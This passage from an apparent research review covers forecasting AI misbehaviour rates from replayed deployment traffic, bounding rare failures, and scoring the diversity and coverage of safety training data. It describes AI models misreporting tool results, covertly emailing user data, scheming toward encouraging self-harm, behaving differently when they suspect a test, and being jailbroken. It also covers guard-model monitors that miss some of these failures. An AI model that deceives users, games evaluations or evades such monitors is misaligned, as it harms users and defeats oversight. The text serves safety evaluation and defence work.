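The left side is the full forecast error. On the right, the first fraction compares the same model in the same environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed prompts. The second fraction compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel if one fraction is above 1 and the other is below 1.

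The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

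The small effect of changed prompts is the more useful finding for someone forecasting before training. It suggests that recent conversations are a reasonable estimate of those in the next few months, at least for ordinary chat. But the comparison covers two releases a few months apart, and a major new feature could change traffic much more. It also measures only how changed prompts affect misbehaviour rates. Topics could shift considerably without changing those rates, and detecting such a shift would require measuring the distance between the two text distributions.

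Traffic also changes between releases. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions, but Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to sample.

OpenAI has since made the method part of its release process. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 to check the environment and found a median error of only a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with chance. But OpenAI had changed its software too much to fairly check the accuracy of the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

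Realistic environments matter partly because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated chats as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations.

Agent tasks are harder to replay because the model's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network access. When a judge was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the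 simulator lacked the added information, the judge picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time.

Simulations of a newer model have been less realistic. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra had about half as many serious problems in the simulation as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI removed tasks where either model had expressed this awareness, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

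Deployment simulation needs a trained candidate model to write the replies, so it can't predict what a dataset will do before training. At that stage, a developer can still use the sampled conversations to estimate the target, $Q$, and compare it with the candidate data. Replaying the conversations with the model before training also gives a starting failure rate. After training, the developer can replay them with the new model to check the earlier forecast before release.

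### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction $p$ of replies. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ randomly chosen replies is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound on $p$ after a sample with no failures, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100,000 replies without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same figure. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of 0.003% would mean 75,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million replies without a failure.

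The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Sampling more replies does not correct for leaving some users out of the sample.

Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one, because an auditor may overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under these assumptions, they could expect about 700,000 conversations to reveal misbehaviours with a rate of at least 0.00286%. If they had only needed to rule out a known failure, the same sample would have bounded its rate at about 0.0004%.

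Calculator hacking is common enough to find by sampling deployment traffic. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

One way to get more information from a sample is to ask how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Language models choose words partly at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt its elicitation probability. If $p_i$ is this probability for prompt $i$, and each of $n$ prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least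 one bad answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. In practice, much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to cause a failure, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those prompts' failure probabilities will be in a larger sample.

Let $Q_p(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests that for large $n$ this often follows

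$$-\log Q_p(n) \approx C n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest prompts in a small test.

Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in $n$. The one-in-10,000 prompt should have a probability of about $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt about 1.7%. A developer could forecast these probabilities from 1,000 prompts without having seen any harmful answers.

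The researchers tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores was too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because a developer relying on them would underestimate the risk.

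Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

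Newer methods can measure such small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where harmful answers are more common and then corrects the estimate for that difference. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safety-trained version of the same model, in which the rare failures are common. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, they needed a thirtieth as many answers as ordinary sampling. Like deployment simulation, these methods measure a model that already exists.

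Adversarial prompts are harder to predict. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Real attackers keep trying until something works and then share it. A jailbreak invented after release doesn't appear in earlier traffic, and its frequency depends on how well it works and how fast it spreads. A formula fitted to earlier traffic can't predict that frequency, so developers still need red-teaming to look for such prompts directly.

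### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Most researchers outside the large AI companies have no private conversations to sample. The best-known public alternative is *WildChat* (2024), whose makers offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect and publish the conversations. They gathered the first million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, about half of them in English.

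The people who accepted this offer were not typical ChatGPT users. The service required no account, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT was unavailable and people testing the limits of what it would write. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the method may also have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. This is useful for safety work because the data may contain more of the prompts that cause trouble, but it makes the data less reliable for estimating how common each kind of request is.

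A larger version, with 4.8 million conversations, needs cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations that probably came from shared networks, and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in activity that was mostly not real conversation. Public collections also differ, so a forecaster who picks one is making a guess about $Q$. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public set.

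Despite these problems, WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was a factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also showed correctly which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

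Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates, partly because some failures are common in every model. Using WildChat to rank the models within each category is a harder test, and the average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57. That is enough to help an outside auditor decide which failures to investigate, but the ranking could easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

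WildChat was much less reliable for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, where the average error was about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A few very large errors must account for most of the difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat conversations contain little of the tool use and long, multi-step work that produce these failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

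## Scoring a dataset's diversity and coverage

A developer with a candidate dataset and a sample of traffic can compute diversity and coverage scores in minutes. Varied training data seems likely to prepare a model for varied traffic, and researchers have found that some diversity scores predict results well in mathematics and general instruction-following. The evidence for safety training is thinner and more mixed, partly because the scores measure different kinds of variation.

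### Scores that compare words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The simplest diversity score divides the number of different n-grams in a dataset by the total number:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word runs in a dataset divided by the total number of two-word runs. The prompts "How do I pick a lock" and "How do I pick a safe" each contain five, and four of the five are the same in both. That makes 6 different runs out of 10, so distinct-2 is 0.6. Researchers call the single-word version the type-token ratio. It falls as a dataset grows, because common words keep recurring, so it is only fair to compare datasets of similar length.

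The compression ratio uses a file-compression program such as gzip, which shortens a text by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier ones:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size before compression}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

A dataset's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size, so 10 megabytes of prompts that shrink to 2 have a ratio of 5. A higher ratio means more repetition and less diversity. Some papers, such as *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), describe the ratio the other way up, so readers have to check whether a higher or lower number means more diversity. The main advantage of compression is speed. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses it because scores that compare every pair of texts can be impractically slow even with a few hundred texts.

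*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also describes compressing the sequence of parts of speech instead of the words. This helps catch a common weakness of machine-written red-team prompts, in which a model fills one template with hundreds of different nouns, so the grammar hardly varies even though the vocabulary does.

None of these scores accounts for meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's the best way into a house without a key?" share no two-word sequences, though a model should probably treat them alike.

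### Scores that compare meanings

Embeddings help with this. The usual way to compare them is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ prompts with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the mean pairwise similarity is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Researchers often report $1 - \bar{s}$, so that a higher number means more diversity. But this score rises little when an already diverse dataset becomes more diverse. Suppose an idealized large dataset contains $m$ equally common kinds of prompt, with a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds. Two randomly chosen prompts are of the same kind with a probability of about $1/m$, so $1 - \bar{s}$ is about $1 - 1/m$, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

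Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative that would give 2, 10 and 100 in these three cases. They borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. To compute the score, put the similarity of every pair of examples in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$ add up to 1 and describe how the variation splits among independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, which is highest when the split is even:

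$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

It ranges from 1, when all the examples are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.6,

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 0.8, \quad \lambda_2 = 0.2$$

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-0.8 \log 0.8 - 0.2 \log 0.2\right) = e^{0.500} \approx 1.65$$

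The two prompts count as about 1.65 effective examples.

The score depends on balance as well as variety, which can be a problem for safety data. A dataset with equal numbers of two unrelated kinds of prompt scores 2, but the score falls to 1.38 if 90% of the prompts are of one kind and to 1.06 if 99% are. Adding ten examples of a new jailbreak to 990 plain requests would therefore hardly change the score, even if those ten were exactly what the model lacked.

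With embeddings of length $d$, the computing time grows in proportion to $d^2 n$, which makes the Vendi score practical for large datasets. The user also chooses the similarity function. Text embeddings mostly reflect topic and phrasing, but a different function could reflect the type of disguise, the language or the effect on a model. A dataset's Vendi score is therefore defined only for a given similarity function.

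### How well diversity scores predict results

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 existing diversity scores on general training data. They used various selection methods to draw 53 datasets of 10,000 examples from one large pool, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each, and measured how well the models answered ordinary requests. Scores based only on vocabulary correlated weakly with performance because good and bad datasets used equally varied words.

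Scores computed from embeddings did better but had systematic flaws. Summing all the pairwise distances in a dataset barely penalizes duplicates, because the total depends mostly on pairs that are far apart. Measuring each example's distance to its nearest neighbour penalizes duplicates too heavily. Distance scores in general overrate collections of outliers and underrate datasets that follow the pool's natural mix of topics.

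Yang and colleagues designed a score, NovelSum, to avoid these faults. It gives more weight to nearby examples and stretches distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar-looking texts. Its correlation with performance was 0.97. This probably overstates how well it would do on new datasets, because they designed it by studying failures on the same 53 datasets, but it also did well with a second model.

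Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, took a different approach and changed what the Vendi score compares. A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the desired answer, and the gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If training on example $z$ changes the weights slightly, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by roughly

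$$\text{constant} \times \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

Two examples with similar gradients therefore teach a model nearly the same thing, even if they look different. Their score, G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient for each prompt and answer, using a small ready-made model with half a billion parameters.
2. Scale each gradient to length 1 and shrink it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves similarities.
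3. Compute the Vendi score from the similarities between these shortened gradients.

To test it, they generated 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks, mathematics problems and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity and trained a model on each. They then measured out-of-distribution performance on seven unseen benchmarks per task. These are the rank correlations between each score and that performance:

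| Score | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Vendi score with text embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| One minus mean pairwise similarity | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word runs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Higher perplexity correlated with worse results in mathematics but better results in language inference, so a forecaster who relied on the mathematics result would have predicted the wrong direction for language inference.

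G-Vendi did best, and a follow-up experiment helps explain why. Jung and colleagues generated one dataset from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas (short descriptions of an imagined author), and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first contains many kinds of reasoning, while the second contains a few kinds presented in many different ways. With 10,000 examples from each, the first gave much better out-of-distribution performance, 54.8 against 38.2 on their scale. G-Vendi ranked the datasets correctly, with scores of 63.2 and 51.9. The Vendi score with text embeddings ranked them in the wrong order, with scores of 22.0 and 24.5.

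This failure is directly relevant to developers of safety data, who also use personas, as *Safety for Whom?* did in its political prompts. The 0.9 correlations are less relevant because neither task involved refusals, which are unusually uniform answers. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on safety data to learn whether gradients still distinguish useful variety from superficial variety there.

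The link between diversity scores and model performance can also be looser within mathematics-style reasoning. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset of solutions to 7,112 questions, written using up to 64 problem-solving strategies. The Vendi score rose with the number of strategies, and the best models tended to be trained on data with high scores, but a higher score didn't always produce a better model.

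Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, give a reason to score whole datasets, whatever formula is used. They built groups of synthetic examples that had the same average usefulness when the examples were tested one at a time. The groups still differed widely in how much they helped when a model trained on their examples together. In the post-training experiments, choosing groups by their joint effect gave average benchmark scores of about 35.2%, compared with 33.5% to 34.2% when choosing by the members' separate effects. The gain is small, and they didn't study safety data. But rating one example at a time, as GPT-4o does in STAR-1, can't show whether a good example repeats others in the dataset.

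### Diversity scores on safety datasets

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of seven datasets and fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the prompts into 100 categories of harmful intent, then computed the entropy, in bits, of how the prompts were spread across the categories. Raising 2 to the power of that entropy gives an effective number of categories, which works like a Vendi score that treats two prompts as similar only if they share a category. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is a test of harmful requests.

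| Training dataset | Type-token ratio | Effective harm categories | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19% | 44% |
| AART | 0.09 | 37 | 2% | 15% |
| ATTAQ | 0.08 | 34 | 1% | 19% |
| SafeRLHF | 0.11 | 38 | 4% | 23% |
| WildChat | 0.12 | 47 | 7% | 29% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.13 | 46 | 7% | 46% |
| WildBreak | 0.15 | 45 | 9% | 14% |
| TRIDENT | 0.18 | 74 | 2% | 9% |

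Diversity did not consistently predict the results across these datasets. TRIDENT is the most diverse by both measures and gave excellent results. But AART and ATTAQ, the least diverse by both measures, gave two of the three lowest attack success rates on HarmBench and beat all but two of the others on AdvBench. HH-RLHF is more diverse than either, yet training on it left the model slightly more vulnerable to AdvBench than before.

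The answers probably explain much of this. HH-RLHF's preferred answers were only the less harmful of two, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote TRIDENT's answers under strict safety instructions. A score computed from prompts doesn't reflect that difference. Wu and colleagues also disguised TRIDENT's prompts with six jailbreak methods and used a disguised version only if it got past the Llama model's defences. This selected for prompts the model couldn't yet handle, which Zhang and colleagues found valuable in itself. The diversity figures in the table come from TRIDENT's prompts before this step. Diversity may well have contributed too, since each type of variety improved safety in Wu and colleagues' ablations, but comparing finished datasets can't show how much.

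*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. Its dataset teaches a model to draft an answer and then check it for safety. The researchers trained one model on 63,000 prompts from a single collection of jailbreaks, and another on the full 80,000, which added prompts from three automated attack methods (PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer). The second model was better at resisting TAP and ReNeLLM, two attack methods that neither model had trained on. The larger size of the full dataset is unlikely to be the reason, since 500 examples from it already gave strong robustness. However, TAP is an extension of PAIR, so it was only mildly out-of-distribution for the second model.

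### Coverage at a radius

To compute coverage, a developer needs a set of target prompts and two more ingredients: a distance $d$ between texts, often 1 minus cosine similarity, and a radius $r$ within which a training example counts as close. For training data $D$ and target prompts $q_1, \dots, q_m$,

$$\text{Cov}_r(D) = \frac{\text{number of } q_j \text{ with } \min_{x \in D} d(x, q_j) \le r}{m}$$

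Suppose a developer takes five harmful prompts from a traffic sample and finds the nearest training example to each. These distances are invented:

| Target prompt | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|
| Asks how to track an ex-partner's phone | 0.08 |
| Asks for a phishing email | 0.15 |
| Asks for the same email in Swahili | 0.22 |
| Hides a request for malware in a long coding task | 0.35 |
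| Tells an agent to delete files that are evidence of a crime | 0.60 |

With a radius of 0.2, coverage is 2 out of 5, or 40%. On the same data, it rises to 60% at a radius of 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. With the radius at 0.2, adding a thousand paraphrases of the phone-tracking request leaves coverage at 40%, while adding one example very close to the last prompt raises it to 60%. Coverage avoids a major fault of diversity scores, because adding varied examples far from anything users send doesn't raise it.

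The radius is hard to choose. It should be small enough that training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on any other prompt within it. A developer could estimate it by plotting an earlier model's failure rate against distance and finding where failures start to rise. But there may be no single distance where this happens. An embedding model built for many languages places translations near each other by design, so the Swahili email might be at a distance of 0.05 and count as covered even if English refusals don't carry over to Swahili.

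Adding up the distance from each target to its nearest training example avoids the need to choose a radius. Yang and colleagues included this sum among their 11 scores, using the pool of available examples as the targets, where a developer would use traffic. The sum underrated datasets of widely spaced examples, even though models trained on them performed well. A model can therefore benefit from examples that aren't close to any cluster of targets, which is hard for any coverage measure to capture.

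### Harm categories and directions in the model

Many developers use harm categories instead of distances, and count a category as covered if the data includes enough examples of it. STAR-1's final trimming step kept its categories balanced. When Wu and colleagues sorted six existing datasets with a guard model, they found that most prompts fell into a few categories, such as violent crime and sexual content. Categories are easy to act on because a developer who sees that one is missing, such as defamation, knows to add examples of it.

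But a list of harms groups prompts the way people do, and the model may group them differently. A plain request for malware and the same request disguised as a film script belong to one category, but the model may have to learn quite different things to handle each. The model may also process two jailbreaks similarly even though people regard them as separate inventions.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) investigated the second possibility. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations they produced in Mistral-7B, a model with weak safety training. The activations for different families of attack overlapped heavily, so a dataset balanced across the families could still contain many prompts that produce similar activations.

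Their method, AutoSkill, selects examples by coverage in this activation space. It first uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to reduce the activations to 25 dimensions. These retain 73% of the variance. It then repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from everything already selected:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x \notin S} \; \min_{s \in S} \lVert z_x - z_s \rVert$$

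Here $S$ is the current selection and $z_x$ is the reduced activation vector of prompt $x$. The procedure is closely related to coverage at a radius because it approximately minimizes the radius at which the selection covers the whole pool.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions plus 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts, selected either by AutoSkill or at random. They then counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 adversarial prompts, WildJailbreak and Skill-Composed:

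| Jailbreak prompts in training | WildJailbreak, AutoSkill | WildJailbreak, random | Skill-Composed, AutoSkill | Skill-Composed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

AutoSkill won all twelve comparisons, but its largest gain was only 37 refusals out of 2,000, or less than two percentage points. On WildJailbreak, 80 selected prompts did as well as 90 random ones. On Skill-Composed, adding ten more random prompts usually helped several times as much as selecting carefully.

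The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison here, which is with prompts selected to be varied in their text embeddings. Without it, the results support choosing varied examples over random ones, which are a weak baseline, but don't show whether activations are a better guide than text. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that grouping examples by text embedding gave almost no advantage over random selection, while using directions in activation space did help. For safety, they also measured only refusals of adversarial prompts, so they would not have detected an increase in over-refusal.

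### Coverage criteria for safety tests

Software engineers have long measured how much of a program their tests exercise, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, adapted the idea to test sets of harmful prompts. Their method, also known by its earlier name RACA, starts from 100 harmful prompts that represent the harms of interest. It finds the 64 main directions in the activations these produce, and computes how strongly each test prompt $x$ activates direction $v_j$:

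$$f_j(x) = v_j \cdot (h(x) - \mu)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation vector and $\mu$ is the average for the 100 starting prompts. Six criteria then score a test set $T$. Three concern single directions:

- The share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold.
- The share of directions that rank among the two strongest for at least one prompt.
- The share of ten intensity levels that the prompts reach, averaged over the directions.

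The remaining three measures concern combinations. The first is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. The other two are based on grouping the starting prompts into 32 clusters. They count how many clusters contain a test prompt, and how many contain one far from the cluster's centre, where the boundary between safe and unsafe may be less clear.

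Wei and colleagues tested the criteria by adding different kinds of prompts to a test set and checking whether the scores changed as they should. The table shows the average change on SorryBench, a set of harmful prompts in 44 categories, across three models. The right-hand column averages five older criteria, which track individual neurons without regard to safety.

| Prompts added to the test set | Change in the six safety criteria | Change in older neuron criteria |
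|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |
| Rephrasings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |

Adding harmless prompts raised scores on the older criteria by far the most, even though such prompts add nothing to a test of refusals. Scores on the new criteria changed little with either rephrasings or harmless prompts. They also rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories in a fixed-size test set from 2 to 5 to 10, so coverage of directions and coverage of categories aren't wholly independent.

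These results are for test sets and don't show that the criteria work for training data. The score ignores harmless prompts, which makes sense for a test of refusals. But harmless training examples do a great deal to prevent over-refusal, and a developer who optimized this score would have no reason to include any. The directions also come from 100 known harmful prompts, so examples of a new kind of harm wouldn't raise the score if they activated none of those directions.

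### Variety in simulated failures

A training experiment from October 2026 gives more favourable evidence for variety. Latent adversarial training adds a vector to a model's activations to push it into answering a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse anyway. Earlier versions usually used a single vector at each step, which tends to produce one style of failure. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained with 512 vectors at once. They chose the vectors to change the model's later activations by a large amount and in different ways. Some led the model to comply directly, and others led it into role-play, code or other languages.

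They then compared four ways of training Qwen2.5-7B: with no added vectors, one vector aimed at a fixed harmful answer, the 64 most dissimilar of the 512 vectors, and all 512. Training with one vector worked better than training with none, and the two larger sets worked much better still. The 64 dissimilar vectors matched the full set in the model's average score on jailbreak tests and in how reliably it refused under all 512 vectors.

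A small, varied set can therefore keep most of the benefit of one eight times its size. The researchers conclude that behavioural coverage matters more than the number of directions, but the comparison only partly supports this because they didn't test 64 random vectors or the 64 most similar ones. If random vectors had done equally well, the result would show only that 512 vectors are more than the method needs.

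The full method also did well on CodeChameleon, an unfamiliar attack format that hides requests inside code. It reduced Qwen's harmfulness score from 23.3 to 6.3, while four earlier methods reduced it only to between 18.9 and 20.2. Over-refusal on borderline harmless prompts rose from 5.6% to 12.5%, which was still less than with the earlier methods. But the variety is in simulated failures that the method generates from the model during training, so a forecaster could not have scored it in advance by examining the dataset.

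### A test on seven unseen kinds of failure

Guard models provide the most direct test of whether varied training data helps with unfamiliar failures. Few developers publish everything they trained on, so it is hard to find a failure that an existing guard model has never seen. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard model on a deliberately restricted dataset. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD.

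The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations. Feng and colleagues took prompts from HH-RLHF, had a model write answers at various levels of harmfulness, and used another model to label the results as safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, which became the test sets:

- Jailbreaks.
- Deception about missing tools, such as claiming that a failed action succeeded.
- Hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else.
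- Insecure code.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim.
- Extreme sycophancy.
- Controlling answers, which subtly push users towards decisions that harm them.

A judge model checked that the excluded failures were rare in the training data. It found the most matches for controlling answers, where 7.8% of training conversations fit the description, though Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to errors by the judge.

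Six guard models of different sizes, trained from two model families, each flagged a conversation when its score exceeded a threshold that only 1% of familiar safe conversations reached. At that threshold, the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but an average of only 31% across the seven kinds absent from that data. Among those seven, it caught 83% of controlling answers and none of the insecure code.

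Feng and colleagues then asked whether more varied training data would help. Adding new kinds of failure and testing on the others isn't enough to answer this, because some kinds resemble each other. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised the 9B model's detection of missing-tool deception from 0.6% to 28.4%. That gain is useful, but it may only reflect the similarity between the two kinds of tool deception.

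To separate the effect of variety from the effect of resemblance between kinds, they compared two settings for each held-out kind. In the "union" setting, they trained six guard models, each on the restricted set plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" setting, they trained a single guard model on the restricted set plus all six other kinds. Both settings use the same examples, so a resemblance between kinds helps both. If the single model catches more, it must have learned something from the combination that it couldn't have learned from any one added kind.

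The table shows results averaged over the six model sizes. The last column counts how many of the six did better in the all-but-one setting than in the union setting.

| Held-out failure | Restricted set only | Union | All-but-one | All-but-one better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 29% | 59% | 76% | 6 of 6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 1% | 13% | 21% | 4 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4 of 6 |
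| Extreme sycophancy | 46% | 56% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Missing tools | under 1% | 21% | 16% | 2 of 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 32% | 52% | 47% | 1 of 6 |
| Controlling answers | 77% | 87% | 79% | 0 of 6 |

Combining the data helped every model on only one failure, scheming. For hidden tool calls, the gain was large in some models and absent in others, and for insecure code it was negligible. For the remaining four failures, the single model did worse on average than the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on data diversity alone and recommend adding detectors that measure distance from the training data.

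The comparison puts diversity at a disadvantage because the union is allowed more false alarms, which gives it more chances to catch failures. Each of the six models in the union wrongly flags 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the union may wrongly flag up to 6%, compared with 1% for the single model. This makes the consistent gain for scheming more impressive and the modest losses elsewhere less worrying.

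A developer deciding what to train on would also look at the first column. Training on all six other kinds improved detection over the restricted set alone in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and failure. More varied data usually helped, but mostly because it included something that resembled the new failure.

Scheming is different, possibly because the test conversations spell out the bad intention. In one example, the assistant writes in its reasoning that its goal is to encourage self-harm without making it obvious. A guard model that has seen bad intentions in several settings may learn to recognize them in general. Insecure code contains no such statement. The harm is often in a single line that looks like any other, and training on the other six kinds doesn't teach a guard model to look for it.

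### When to expect a diversity score to predict transfer

MOOD also shows how little we can infer about an absolute failure rate from a diversity score. The training set that leaves out scheming and the one that leaves out insecure code share the restricted set and five of their six added kinds, so any reasonable score would probably rate them about equally diverse. Guard models trained on the first set caught 76% of the scheming, and those trained on the second caught 3% of the insecure code. A diversity score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't take the target into account.

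Ranking several draft datasets against one target is more realistic. The successes of Yang and colleagues and Jung and colleagues suggest that this works when diversity is one of the few things that varies. Each team drew its datasets from a single pool, compared datasets of equal size and tried to hold the quality of the examples constant. A developer choosing which 10,000 examples to keep from a pool of 500,000, all with answers from the same model, is in a similar position. These conditions don't hold when comparing HH-RLHF with TRIDENT, because differences in the answers can easily outweigh differences in diversity.

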